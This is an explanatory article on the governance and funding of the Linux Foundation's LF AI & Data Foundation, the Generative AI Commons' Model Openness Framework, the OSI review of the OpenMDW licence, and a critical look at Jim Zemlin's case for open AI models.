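# Jim Zemlin, LF AI and Data, and the Generative AI Commons

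## The Linux Foundation's AI foundation and how it is governed

Jim Zemlin is the executive director of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that hosts software projects on which competing companies work together. Founded in 2000, it is named after Linux, the operating system whose development it supports. Its other projects include Kubernetes, which manages software across large groups of machines, and PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, which began at Meta. Its board of directors includes Zemlin and employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Huawei, according to the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). In his letter for the report, Zemlin called the arrival of AI "the most significant technology transformation of the past two centuries".

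The LF AI & Data Foundation (LF AI and Data) is the Linux Foundation's umbrella foundation for AI. It is funded by its members and hosts many separate projects, providing them with shared legal, financial and administrative services. In September 2023 it launched the Generative AI Commons, a group best known for a system that grades how open a model is.

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. AI models fit that definition awkwardly because a model is more than code. Its output also depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers it learns in training. A developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and training code private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code are also published.

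Neutral governance means that no single company owns a project or can decide its direction alone. It is separate from licensing, because one company can still control every change to a program with an open source licence.

### From deep learning to AI and data

The Linux Foundation launched the LF Deep Learning Foundation on 26 March 2018 at a networking conference in Los Angeles (Linux Foundation, 2018). The ten founding members were Amdocs, AT&T, B.Yond, Baidu, Huawei, Nokia, Tech Mahindra, Tencent, Univa and ZTE. Most ran telephone networks or sold equipment and software to companies that did. Baidu and Tencent were Chinese internet companies, and Univa served businesses with large computing clusters.

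The first project, Acumos, came from the telecoms industry. AT&T and Tech Mahindra supplied the initial code for the platform, on which people could build, find and share AI models. Baidu promised EDL, a tool for scheduling training jobs, and Tencent promised Angel, a system for training large models across many machines. The Linux Foundation announced in *LF Deep Learning Foundation Advances Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that five more companies, including Intel and Red Hat, had joined that August. By June 2022 the foundation's technical council had a proposal to retire Acumos on its agenda, according to the meeting archive in the LF AI & Data Foundation's *Technical Advisory Council (TAC)*.

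On 22 May 2019 the body took the name LF AI Foundation (2019). It then hosted five projects, and "deep learning", which refers to neural networks with many layers, had become too narrow a label for them. The announcement, *LF Deep Learning Becomes LF AI Foundation to Encompass Growing Portfolio*, also cited the growth of a catalogue of open source AI projects from 80 to more than 170 in six months. The LF AI & Data Foundation compiles the catalogue from work across the industry, so the figure does not measure the foundation's own size.

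LF AI merged with ODPi on 26 October 2020. ODPi was a five-year-old nonprofit that worked on common standards for "big data" software, particularly Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large data sets across many computers. Ibrahim Haddad, who ran LF AI at the time, gave the reasons for the merger in the Linux Foundation's *New AI & Data Foundation Combines Industry's Fastest-Growing Open Source Developments* (2020). LF AI was adding about one project a month, and several of these were already data projects. He expected the merger to make it easier for AI and data tools to work together and to give members more for their money. ODPi brought two projects, Egeria and OpenDS4All, which kept their existing technical governance.

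### Who pays and who votes

LF AI and Data began as a fund inside the Linux Foundation, with a board to direct the spending. The rules are in the Linux Foundation's *The LF Deep Learning Foundation Charter* (2018). The foundation revised its election rules in 2024, but in early 2025 it still quoted the charter's clauses on the technical council in their 2018 wording.

A company must belong to the Linux Foundation before it can join LF AI & Data and choose a membership tier. Premier membership costs $170,000 a year, or $150,000 for a company that already pays Linux Foundation dues, according to the LF AI & Data Foundation's *Join LF AI & Data*. General membership costs from $15,000 for the smallest companies to $60,000 for the largest, with a discount for existing Linux Foundation members. Universities and nonprofits can become Associate members for free.

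A member's representation on the governing board depends on how much it pays. Under the charter, each Premier member appoints one person to the board. General members elect one representative for every ten General members, with a minimum of one and a maximum of three. Associates have no seat, and the chair of the technical council takes the remaining one. A company, counted together with its parent and subsidiaries, can have at most two people on the board, and it gets the second only if one of its employees chairs the technical council.

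The board approves the budget, elects a chair and a treasurer, sets policy and creates committees. It meets in private unless it decides otherwise. Decisions at a meeting require a simple majority, with at least half the voting representatives present. Changing the charter requires two-thirds of the whole board and the Linux Foundation's consent.

These rules stop any one company from outvoting the others, but they do much less to limit the Premier members as a group. Thirteen companies held that rank in early 2025, and under the charter's formula they would have had 13 votes on a board of at most 17, enough to pass a budget or amend the charter without any General member's agreement.

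The Linux Foundation has no vote on this board, but it holds the funds and has final authority over their use, and the chair can ask it to help settle a tied vote. It also set itself a fee of 9% on the first $1 million the AI foundation raises each year and 6% on anything above that. If thirteen Premier members each paid $150,000, they would bring in $1.95 million, and the fee at the 2018 rates would be $147,000.

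The Technical Advisory Council (TAC) handles technical matters and coordinates the hosted projects. It writes the rules for how projects advance, subject to the board's approval, and recommends which projects should get money. Each Premier member and each project that has reached the top stage has one vote on the council. The LF AI & Data Foundation's list of voting members from early 2025 had 14 companies and 12 projects. Huawei and ZTE were the only two of the ten founders still on the list, which also included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Databricks.

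The project seats seem to balance the companies' influence, though a member company may well employ the person in the seat. For example, Jim Spohrer became TAC chair in May 2020 as the representative of ONNX, a format for moving models between tools, according to the LF AI & Data Foundation's *LF AI & Data Election Results History*. He was also a director at IBM.

Under election rules that the LF AI & Data Foundation (2024) adopted in August 2024, only Premier members can supply the board's chair and treasurer. General members can stand for chair of the TAC only if no Premier member has nominated anyone after two weeks. Officers who leave their employer must give up the post.

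In practice, the foundation's governance has often suffered from too little interest. Nobody stood for treasurer in November 2021, and the post was still vacant in the next list of officers. The TAC had so much trouble reaching a quorum that, since December 2022, members who miss two meetings in a row lose their vote until they attend two in a row.

### How a project joins and what the donor gives up

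Projects pass through three stages, each with its own requirements. The table combines the LF AI & Data Foundation's guide for prospective projects with the shorter list in its *LF AI & Data Project Incubation Levels*. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which appears in the first row, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licences under it. Stars are bookmarks that users leave on the code-hosting site GitHub. The badges certify that a project follows a checklist of good security and development practice.

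| Stage | Main requirements | Who must vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | OSI-approved licence; support from a member; neutral ownership of the name and accounts; participation open to non-members | TAC |
| Incubation | At least two contributing organisations; 300 stars; a technical steering committee with a chair; silver badge | TAC and governing board |
| Graduated | Code from at least five organisations; 1,000 stars; gold badge; a year of steady code changes; one collaboration with another hosted project | Two-thirds of the TAC, and the governing board |

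The shorter list includes only a TAC vote for Incubation. The longer guide also requires a board vote, as does an LF AI & Data Foundation article on the three stages. The TAC reviews projects every year. A lifecycle document that the foundation drafted in 2020 adds a fourth stage, Archive, for projects that have come to an end.

The number of contributing organisations matters most for neutral governance. A project written almost entirely by one company can enter the Sandbox if its rules let others take part, but it cannot graduate until they do. A place in the foundation is therefore weak evidence that several companies share control of a project, and graduation is much better evidence.

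Horovod is an example of a donated project. Engineers at Uber created it to spread the training of a neural network over many processors. The TAC heard the proposal and held a vote on 6 December 2018, and the Linux Foundation announced the donation a week later in *LF Deep Learning Welcomes Horovod Distributed Training Framework as Newest Project* (2018). The current stages were introduced later.

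Under the charter, any project's trademark must be transferred to LF Projects, LLC, a company that holds such marks and lets others use them under a published policy. The LF AI & Data Foundation's *Technical Project Getting Started Checklist* also includes the website domain in its standard list of transfers.

The copyright in the code stays with its existing holders. The LF AI & Data Foundation's *Host Your Project* explains that there is no need to transfer it because the open source licence already lets everybody use the code.

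The maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, also stay after it is donated. In *Services for Projects*, the LF AI Foundation promised that "existing committers still control your project" and asked only that they write down a neutral process for making decisions. The same people may still run the project just after the donation, but an outsider can now earn a place among them under written rules.

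A donated project gets a vote later, and the vote belongs to the project rather than the donor. Horovod, which Uber donated, came up for graduation in August 2020 and had a seat on the TAC by early 2025, but Uber was not on the TAC's list. A donor that wants its own vote has to buy a Premier membership like any other company, or join as a General member and help elect that tier's few representatives.

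So a company in Uber's position keeps its copyright, its engineers' standing in the project and the same right as everyone else to build products on the code. It loses exclusive use of the name, which matters more than it may sound. The company could still make its later work proprietary, since it owns the copyright in that work. But it would have to sell the result under a new name, while the project continued under the old one with whoever chose to stay.

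### Growth and present leadership

The foundation started in 2018 with one project and had five by May 2019. LF AI had 25 members just before it merged with ODPi in October 2020. After the merger, the foundation had 22 projects and the support of more than 60 companies and 20 universities. Seven new project applications went before the TAC between April and September 2023, the month the Generative AI Commons began.

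In June 2026 the LF AI & Data Foundation's home page showed 67 projects. Its page for prospective donors shows 68 but has the same totals for code and contributors, so these counts are probably rough. They also include projects at every stage. Twelve graduated projects were on the TAC in early 2025, so perhaps one project in five had passed the five-organisation test.

Mark Collier, who co-founded the open source cloud project OpenStack in 2010, is executive director of LF AI and Data. He holds the same post at the PyTorch Foundation, a separate Linux Foundation body, and is the Linux Foundation's general manager for AI and infrastructure, according to the biography accompanying his *Why I'm Joining the PyTorch Foundation*.

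It is unclear who chairs the board because two rosters list different people. The LF AI & Data Foundation's *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff* lists Brad Topol of IBM as chair and Ezequiel Lanza of Intel as head of the TAC. A second roster, *Governing Board*, lists Zhipeng Huang of Huawei and Adam Miller of Red Hat in those roles. Both include a biography that mentions July 2025, and elections take place early each year, so one roster most likely dates from before the 2026 vote and the other from after it.

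The foundation has continued to expand its work in 2026. In February its Open Model Initiative, which develops open models that handle more than one kind of data, entered a second phase, the LF AI & Data Foundation reported. On 9 June the foundation launched a working group on DocLang, a proposed open standard for "AI-native" documents, according to the Linux Foundation's newsroom. Its latest addition is AIRSEAI, a robotics project from a research institute in Shenzhen that is meant to let robot hardware and AI models from different makers work together, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* (26 August 2026).

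## The Generative AI Commons and how it grades a model's openness

The Generative AI Commons started in September 2023 and is open to anyone. It promotes open source and open science in generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Its first project was RWKV, a family of language models that use recurrent networks instead of the transformer design behind most chatbots.

Matt White of the Linux Foundation directed the group at first. By December 2023 it had more than 100 active members, VentureBeat reported, and White planned to host a growing number of models, datasets and applications under neutral governance. Members had also begun work on a framework for judging how open a model is.

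LF AI & Data announced that Anni Lai of Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary, had won the 2024 election for chair and that Alexy Khrabrov of IBM had become vice chair. Arnaud Le Hors, also of IBM, later took over as vice chair, and by May 2026 he and Lai were co-chairs. The group had four workstreams at the end of 2023 and five in 2024, including Responsible AI. Two of the five merged that August. By May 2026 only two workstreams remained, Responsible AI and a new one called Exploration, which tries out ideas about AI agents and robotics.

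In a presentation that month (*MOT*), Le Hors (2026) listed two major deliverables: the Model Openness Framework (MOF), which grades model releases, and the Responsible Generative AI Framework. The rest of his list was webinars, guest speakers and blog posts, with no hosted models or datasets. The Commons therefore seems to have become mainly a standards group, a narrower role than White described in 2023.

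The responsible AI framework has nine principles on familiar topics such as safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and environmental impact. The workstream has compared them with TrustyAI, a Red Hat toolkit, and is contributing to ISO 42003, a handbook that accompanies an international standard on managing AI. In May 2026 the workstream was considering a revision to cover agents. The MOF is much more demanding than these principles, which are broad enough for most developers to endorse, because a model can fail to meet it.

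### Completeness and openness

The MOF is a response to openwashing, the practice of calling a restricted model open. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) found in *The Model Openness Framework* that most models companies promoted as open source came with little beyond the architecture and the final weights. Many also had licences that limited their use. Part of the problem was that "open" could mean that a model was free to download, that its licence was permissive or that its developer had published the training data.

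White and colleagues therefore distinguished completeness from openness. Completeness is the degree to which a developer has released the materials used to make a model. Openness is whether those materials carry licences without restrictions on use, which is a yes-or-no matter for each item. A developer who publishes only the weights, under a permissive licence, has made an open but incomplete release. A release can also be complete but not open, if the developer publishes everything under a licence that bans certain uses.

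The framework grades a model's completeness only if the model first qualifies as open. The paper gives the example of two older models that an earlier scheme had counted as open, GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI and BLOOM from the BigScience collaboration. Under the MOF, GPT-J still qualifies because it has the Apache 2.0 licence. BLOOM's OpenRAIL licence restricts some uses, so it gets no grade, however much its makers disclosed.

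A missing licence also rules a model out. According to figures that White and colleagues cited, about 65% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence.

### The three classes

The MOF divides a release into 17 components, each either code, data or documentation. It grades the release by class, with Class I the highest, and each class requires everything in the class below it.

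| Class | What it requires | What users can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use, modify and redistribute the model, including in products |
| II, Open Tooling | Class III, plus code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools | Study the training process and check benchmark claims |
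| I, Open Science | Class II, plus a research paper, training datasets, data preprocessing code, intermediate weights | Audit the whole process and build a similar model |

Model cards and data cards are short documents that describe models and datasets, respectively. Intermediate weights are copies of the model saved partway through training. Two components, sample outputs and metadata, are optional.

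Code needs an OSI-approved licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. The preferred licence for documentation is a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. The framework treats weights as data, and the preferred licence for them is CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a Linux Foundation licence for datasets. White and colleagues argued that software licences suit weights badly because most do not mention data, which leaves the right to modify and redistribute weights legally unclear. The MOF still accepts software licences for weights because many developers already release weights under them.

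To grade a model, its developer lists everything that went into making it, matches the list to the 17 components and checks each licence. The model gets the highest class for which every required component is present and properly licensed. If the training code is missing, for example, the model drops to Class III. A model whose weights have a restrictive licence doesn't qualify for any class.

LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (version 1.0, December 2024) sets out the formal rules. It keeps the paper's three classes and its components, and Le Hors was still presenting the same classes in May 2026. The specification lists four small differences from the paper. For example, developers can combine the data card with the model card and have more choice of format for the configuration file, which records the components and their licences.

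The specification is less clear about whether developers must include that file. Its list of differences from the paper includes making the file recommended instead of required, but its section on the file still has the old wording, which requires one in every release. It is also unclear whether supporting tools are required. They are optional in Le Hors's presentation, but the specification requires any that the developer built itself.

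### Grading two recent models

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, has no MOF class because Class III requires weights that people can use for any purpose, and Meta's licence restricts use. Anyone who accepts its terms can download the weights, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Michael Dolan, the Linux Foundation's senior vice president for legal and strategic programmes, explained in *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), on the OSI's licence review mailing list, that the licence also has acceptable use rules and ends if the user brings certain intellectual property claims. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, and calling it open source would be openwashing.

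Olmo 3, by contrast, meets the hardest requirements of Class I. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released it in November 2025 with its training data, code and intermediate weights, and put the final weights under Apache 2.0. The remaining requirements are mostly formalities, such as open licences for the research paper and the model card.

Class III also requires openly licensed documentation, so on a strict reading even a release like Olmo 3 would not qualify for any class if its model card had no licence. A failed grade may therefore reflect either an easily fixed clerical slip or secrecy.

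### How far to trust a grade

No central authority checks the grades. The Commons runs a website, the Model Openness Tool, that calculates a model's class from the licences its developers enter and gives them a badge to display. Anyone who thinks a developer has misrepresented a model can file a dispute. White and colleagues acknowledged that the system relies on developers' honesty, and the only penalty they named for a false claim was damage to the developer's reputation.

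Disputes probably work better for checking openness than completeness, because an outsider can read a licence and see that it restricts use, but would find it much harder to tell that a developer has left out one of its training datasets.

Honest mistakes are also likely. While counting the models that used its licence, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW project found that the listing for one Chinese model, OpenSeek-Small, had at times named a different licence from the one in the model's files (*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, 2026).

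Developers in Class I, "Open Science", must provide their training datasets, but these can be under any licence or none, which is a weaker rule than the name suggests. The paper allows unlicensed data in its table of licences but says in its list of limitations that data must have an open licence. The specification resolves this conflict by adopting the looser rule.

That choice makes practical sense because training data often includes text that belongs to thousands of other people, and a developer cannot license what it does not own. A stricter rule would leave Class I nearly empty. But under the looser rule, a researcher may be able to inspect the data without having the right to copy it, and so may not be free to rebuild the model. White and colleagues left the wider question of copyrighted training data to courts and legislators, though they encouraged developers to use authorised material.

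The specification also excludes safety, bias, security, privacy and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so a grade doesn't indicate whether a model is safe. Developers must publish evaluation results, but they choose what to evaluate. White and colleagues expected this criticism and replied that openness lets outsiders audit a model. That is a fair answer for Class I, where auditors get the data and code, but a much weaker one for Class III, where they get the weights and the developer's description of how it made them.

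White and colleagues also conceded that the framework does not fit every kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and that three classes may be too few to capture every difference between releases. They said they might refine the criteria.

### The OSI's definition

The OSI published its own Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Unlike the MOF, it gives a single yes or no. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights and the code used to process the data and to train and run the system. The developer can keep the training data private but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

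That puts the OSI's definition of open source AI between the MOF's Class II and Class I. A Class II model can fail to meet the definition, because Class II does not require the data preprocessing code. A model that meets the definition can still miss Class I if its developers keep the datasets private.

### OpenMDW

Dolan wrote that researchers who wanted to meet the MOF's licensing rules struggled to work out which licence belonged on which part of a release, and asked for a single licence that would cover everything. The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW in 2025 to provide one. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped draft it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025).

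OpenMDW lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". These materials are one or more models and any related data, code and documents that the developer provides under the licence. The permission covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets. Anyone who passes the materials on must keep the licence text and the existing notices. The licence puts no conditions on what people do with a model's output, and the developer gives no warranty.

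OpenMDW does not require a complete release. A developer can put it on the weights alone, or use it for the weights and choose another licence for the data. Caldeira (2025) explained in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* that the licence deals with openness and leaves completeness to the MOF. Companies that will not publish their training data can therefore use it, but an OpenMDW label is not evidence that a developer has disclosed anything beyond the files it chose to release.

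Version 1.1 of the licence came out on 28 May 2026. The same day, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use it for future releases in four model families: Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron. Zemlin said that adopting the licence gives organisations "greater confidence to build, contribute, and deploy AI systems in the open".

By the end of August, the OpenMDW project had counted 48 groups of model releases under either version of the licence, from 12 publishers. Nvidia accounted for 30 of them, so much of the licence's success so far depends on one company.

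### The OSI review

Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the OSI on 13 August 2026. Most of the argument since then has been about its one substantive change. Under version 1.0, people lost their rights to the materials if they sued someone claiming that the materials infringed a patent. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright claims, with an exception for people who were sued first. Corporate lawyers had asked for the change, and Dolan said Nvidia's earlier model licence had inspired it.

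Richard Fontana of Red Hat raised the first objection within an hour. Many programmers believe that AI companies have trained models on their code unlawfully. Fontana (2026) pointed out in *For Approval* that a programmer who sued over this could lose the right to use the model and any software released with it. He knew of no OSI-approved licence that worked this way.

Dolan replied that people should not be able to use a model under licence while arguing in court that it is unlawful. Older licences applied that principle to patents because patents were then the main legal threat to software. For AI models, copyright is the more likely threat, since developers build them from huge collections of existing work. He added that a claim about a model's output would not end anyone's licence unless it also alleged that the model itself infringed.

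The open source lawyer Pamela Chestek opposed version 1.1, arguing that patent and copyright claims are different. A company can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists, but infringing a copyright requires copying. She argued that the clause would therefore punish an innocent author for suing over infringement that might be deliberate. She also read it as stopping the author from suing at all. Dolan was more convincing on that last point, because the author can still sue and win damages, and gives up only the licence to the model. He cited SCO, a software company that claimed Linux infringed its rights while still distributing Linux itself.

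How much an author would lose depends on what counts as the Model Materials, which the licence leaves vague. The licence can cover several models and doesn't require them to be released together. Fontana warned that a cautious user might therefore have to treat everything a company ever releases under OpenMDW-1.1 as a single package, so that a lawsuit over one model could end the user's rights to all of them. He suggested having developers list what each release contains, or limiting the clause to the weights. Either change would address much of the objection and keep Dolan's principle.

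The reviewers also disagreed about precedent. Simon Phipps (2026) had seen no approved licence that ended anyone's rights over a copyright claim. The next day Dolan cited one, the OCLC Research licence, which ends if the user brings any intellectual property claim. The idea is therefore not entirely new to the OSI, but one little-known licence is weak support for it.

Fontana questioned whether the new clause was needed, since many developers, recently including Meta, release models under Apache 2.0 or MIT. He also assumed that no model released under OpenMDW would meet the OSI's AI definition. That could affect the outcome, because another participant, McCoy Smith, said in a message Fontana quoted on 28 August that the OSI judges AI licences against both that definition and its older one for software.

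The OSI had made no decision by the end of August. Chestek was willing to approve version 1.0 if the drafters fixed a passage that seems to make users responsible for clearing other people's rights. Dolan accepted that the wording could be clearer, but he expected people to use version 1.1 instead. On 31 August reviewers were still debating whether the loss of rights was proportionate.

The decision also affects the MOF, whose specification requires an OSI-approved licence for a model's code, even in Class III. Until the OSI approves OpenMDW, a model released entirely under that licence, as the Linux Foundation intends, does not strictly qualify for any class.

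## Zemlin's argument for open models

Zemlin made his case for open models on 12 December 2023, in the opening keynote at AI.dev, a Linux Foundation conference in San Jose. Regulators were still deciding how to treat these models. European Union officials had signalled that the AI Act might exempt open models, and the White House had directed a telecoms agency, by executive order, to make recommendations by July 2024.

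Zemlin argued that generative AI "was built on open technology" but that companies were starting to move towards closed models. He said openness would bring transparency, trust, competition and innovation. He called open innovation a form of free expression and dismissed calls to restrict open AI as "futile at best", according to SiliconANGLE's *As enterprises adopt AI, open-source leaders worry about regulatory and proprietary issues* (2023).

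Most of these premises are reasons to want open models, but the claim about futility, if true, matters even to people who think open models are dangerous.

### Open tools and closed models

Zemlin's historical premise is well supported. Language models depend on open source tools such as PyTorch and on the transformer design, which Google published in 2017.

Closed models also depend on open source tools. Ray, an open source project that spreads AI work across many machines, helps OpenAI train and run its models, as Zemlin (2026) noted in *Sometimes you eat the bear. Sometimes the bear eats you*, his keynote slides for the Linux Foundation's North American summit. This history is a good argument for keeping the tools open, but it has little bearing on whether a company should publish the finished model.

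Zemlin also cited a survey by the Linux Foundation's research group, in which 41% of respondents preferred open source generative AI, 9% preferred proprietary products, and 95% supported neutral governance. Half the respondents must have expressed neither preference, and the 41% is only a plurality, although VentureBeat reported that a majority wanted open source.

Neither SiliconANGLE nor VentureBeat reported the survey's sample size or the wording of its questions. A survey by an open source foundation may well reach people who already like open source. The 95% figure is especially hard to interpret without the wording, since almost anyone would endorse neutrality if they didn't have to give anything up for it. At most, the survey shows that open models were popular with the people the foundation reached, not that they are safer or better.

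### What weights reveal

Zemlin told the conference that openness helps people understand how models work and make decisions. How much it helps depends on what the developer publishes.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it privately, test it as often as they like and retrain it for a new purpose. Access to the weights also improves transparency, because researchers can study the model's internal calculations, which companies hide when they sell access to a model over the internet.

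However, the weights alone don't allow a full audit, because they don't include a record of the training data. White and colleagues also pointed out that outsiders often cannot reproduce a developer's test results, and that few developers disclose whether they filter or alter a model's inputs and outputs.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, comes much closer to the transparency Zemlin described. Its director of machine learning, Chris Albon, said in May 2024 that it used more than 400 models and published the training code, evaluations and internal documentation for all of them, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *To share or not to share* (2024).

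Zemlin has often used "open" more loosely than his foundation's framework does. On the same panel as Albon, he said that Meta had "open sourced" Llama 3, and Meta's representative then explained that the company did not release its training data. In his 2026 slides, he listed Llama 4 among the leading open models, although its licence keeps it out of every MOF class.

Access to the weights doesn't guarantee trust either. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Although anyone could download and test these models, the committees did not trust them, and concluded that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

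According to ITPro's *The future of generative AI lies in open source*, Zemlin has also suggested that open source could help address hallucinations (false model output presented as fact) and security risks, and help people tell real content from AI-generated content. His examples in 2024 were C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from, and tools that detect bias. But OpenAI, which keeps its main models closed, had spoken about C2PA at the same event. These are good arguments for open safety tools, but companies can use such tools without publishing any weights.

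### Competition and innovation

Zemlin's case is strongest on competition. *We Have No Moat* (Zemlin, February 2025) revisits a memo by a Google engineer that leaked in May 2023. The engineer warned that neither Google nor OpenAI could hold off the open source community, and urged Google to work with it instead.

That August, at the foundation's European summit, Zemlin argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown open models could be "equally performant". He credited its success to China's decades of investment in open source. He saw gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI had just released, as further validation, according to InfoQ's *Zemlin at Open Source Summit EU*.

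The gpt-oss release is weaker evidence than Zemlin suggested. It shows that OpenAI saw some value in publishing weights, but the company kept its strongest models closed.

Zemlin himself was more cautious in his letter for the Linux Foundation's 2025 annual report. He acknowledged "a gap in state-of-the-art models" and wrote that there was no "Linux" of AI models able to compete with the large proprietary systems. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks about DeepSeek a few months earlier. He seems to have been conceding a gap in performance, since the letter is about competing with proprietary systems. He may also have meant that no open model was a shared base that rival companies build together, as Linux is, which was true.

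By May 2026 Zemlin was confident again. According to his slides for the North American summit, open models were three to six months behind closed ones and had about 90% of their performance at a sixth of the price, and open models' share of global usage had risen from 1% in 2024 to 30%.

Open models had not caught up even on these figures, but they may not need to. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026), writing about the summit, suggested that most users may consider a certain level of ability "good enough", and that open models could reach it soon. For example, a company that wants to sort customer emails has little reason to pay six times as much for a slightly better model.

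Zemlin also cited an estimate that businesses miss out on $24.8 billion a year by not using open models more. The estimate is not independent, because it was produced by Frank Nagle, the Linux Foundation's chief economist. And if open models are so much cheaper and nearly as good, companies must have some reason for not using them more, such as the cost of switching, doubts about security or the missing 10% of performance.

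The House committees' findings support Zemlin on adoption. The committees found that American companies were choosing Chinese models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese models for tasks including customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

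But the committees found that much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress came from American models. According to federal investigations, major developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of closed models and copy their abilities. State funds and subsidised computing also helped the developers charge low prices despite heavy losses.

If that is right, open models have increased competition for customers, but their rapid progress cannot all be credited to open collaboration, because it partly depends on closed models that others paid to develop. Three of the five model families on Zemlin's 2026 list of leading open models were Chinese (Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM), so this problem affects much of his evidence.

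The foundation has been less sure than Zemlin that open models will keep up on their own. Participants in a forum it held recommended finding more funding to keep open projects competitive with proprietary models, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source and the Future of AI* (2026).

### The call for open data

In the 2025 letter, Zemlin also wrote that the open source community had no good way to secure data for AI developers at scale. He made this a main theme of his 2026 keynote, where one slide read, "Open weights without open data is half a movement". The MOF similarly treats weights alone as an incomplete release, but Zemlin was mainly concerned with competition. He argued that the leading labs were winning because of proprietary training data and exclusive licensing deals.

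Zemlin named three obstacles to open data: copyright lawsuits, websites that block the programs that collect text for training, and governments that treat data as a national asset. He was still optimistic, because developers had responded to closed technology with open alternatives before. Linux followed closed versions of Unix, and Kubernetes followed closed cloud systems.

The open response succeeded in all these cases. Zemlin gave a less encouraging example in 2024, when he said that everyone writes AI software for CUDA, which belongs to the chipmaker Nvidia. An open alternative existed, but he said only that it might widen access in the future.

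He proposed an international consortium that would buy data for everyone, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He estimated that licensing the major publishers' entire catalogue would cost between $1 billion and $3 billion, and suggested that an industry spending hundreds of billions on data centres could afford $5 billion for data. At least three labs were already paying publishers separately, so a joint purchase could save money.

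The estimate looks low. By Zemlin's own figures, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit by authors, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years. Permission to train on a book is also much narrower than permission to give everyone a copy. A publisher that allowed free copies would have little left to sell, so it would presumably charge far more. A consortium that bought only training rights would lower costs for its members, but the data would still be closed to everybody else.

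Zemlin's model for this kind of cooperation is the Overture Maps Foundation, in which Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and TomTom pool map data. It shows that rivals can share data, but three of those four companies make their money from things other than maps, while a publisher's product is the text itself.

### Free expression and regulation

At AI.dev, Zemlin described open innovation as "a basic freedom of expression". This description fits the research paper and training code in a model release better than it fits the weights. The paper and code explain ideas to readers, while the weights are billions of numbers that people download and run without reading.

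If publishing weights counts as speech, regulators have a reason to be careful about limiting it, but it doesn't follow that every restriction is wrong. People who accept the premise still have to decide which dangers would justify a limit.

Zemlin faced that question on 29 May 2024, at the AI Governance Day of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The panel included Isabella Hampton of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, as well as representatives of Meta, Google and the Wikimedia Foundation.

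Zemlin wanted governments to leave the developers of open technology alone and regulate the companies that use it. He compared AI to aviation, where, he said, aircraft and air traffic control run on open source software but the airlines carry the regulatory burden. The official report, ITU's *AI Governance Day*, misquoted him on this point. It ended his quote with "Upstream", the first word of his next sentence, which makes him seem to want the burden on the original developers. Digital Watch's transcript makes clear that he asked for the opposite.

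Hampton argued that open source was "a means to an end and not the end itself". She agreed that it had been good for transparency and competition. But she wanted society to get better at evaluating what models can do, and then to decide case by case which ones to open. For models that were too risky to open, she hoped to find other ways of spreading power, such as public computing resources for researchers.

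Zemlin responded to worries about misuse by saying that people could speculate about a future artificial general intelligence, but that there were immediate problems to solve, and he put market concentration first. He also warned against closing down a "$9 trillion shared asset", a figure from Nagle's research at Harvard on the value of open source software. A rule about releasing the weights of powerful models would not affect Linux or PyTorch, so counting their value as a cost of the rule is misleading.

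The aviation comparison has a similar weakness. An airline is a known company that can lose its licence, unlike a criminal who downloads a model. Regulators also certify aircraft designs before airlines fly them, so they don't leave everything to the operator. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta otherwise agreed with Zemlin, but she would not put responsibility only on downstream users, because there are some precautions only the model's developer can take.

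Hampton had the better argument about how to make the decision. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release, so it makes sense to evaluate the model first. But her approach works only for developers who are willing to hold a model back, or whose governments can make them do so.

### Whether restriction is futile

White and colleagues listed two properties of open models that explain why Hampton's caution matters. Developers can't withdraw access to a model after releasing it, and they can't monitor how people use it. A company that runs a closed model can quickly cut off an attacker's account or add a new safeguard, but developers can't do either for copies of the weights on other people's machines. White and colleagues counted both properties as benefits as well as risks, and cited a review that favoured openness on balance.

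The benefits became clearer in June 2026, when the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) treats the episode as a warning about European dependence on foreign systems. A business that had downloaded an open-weight model would not have lost access to it.

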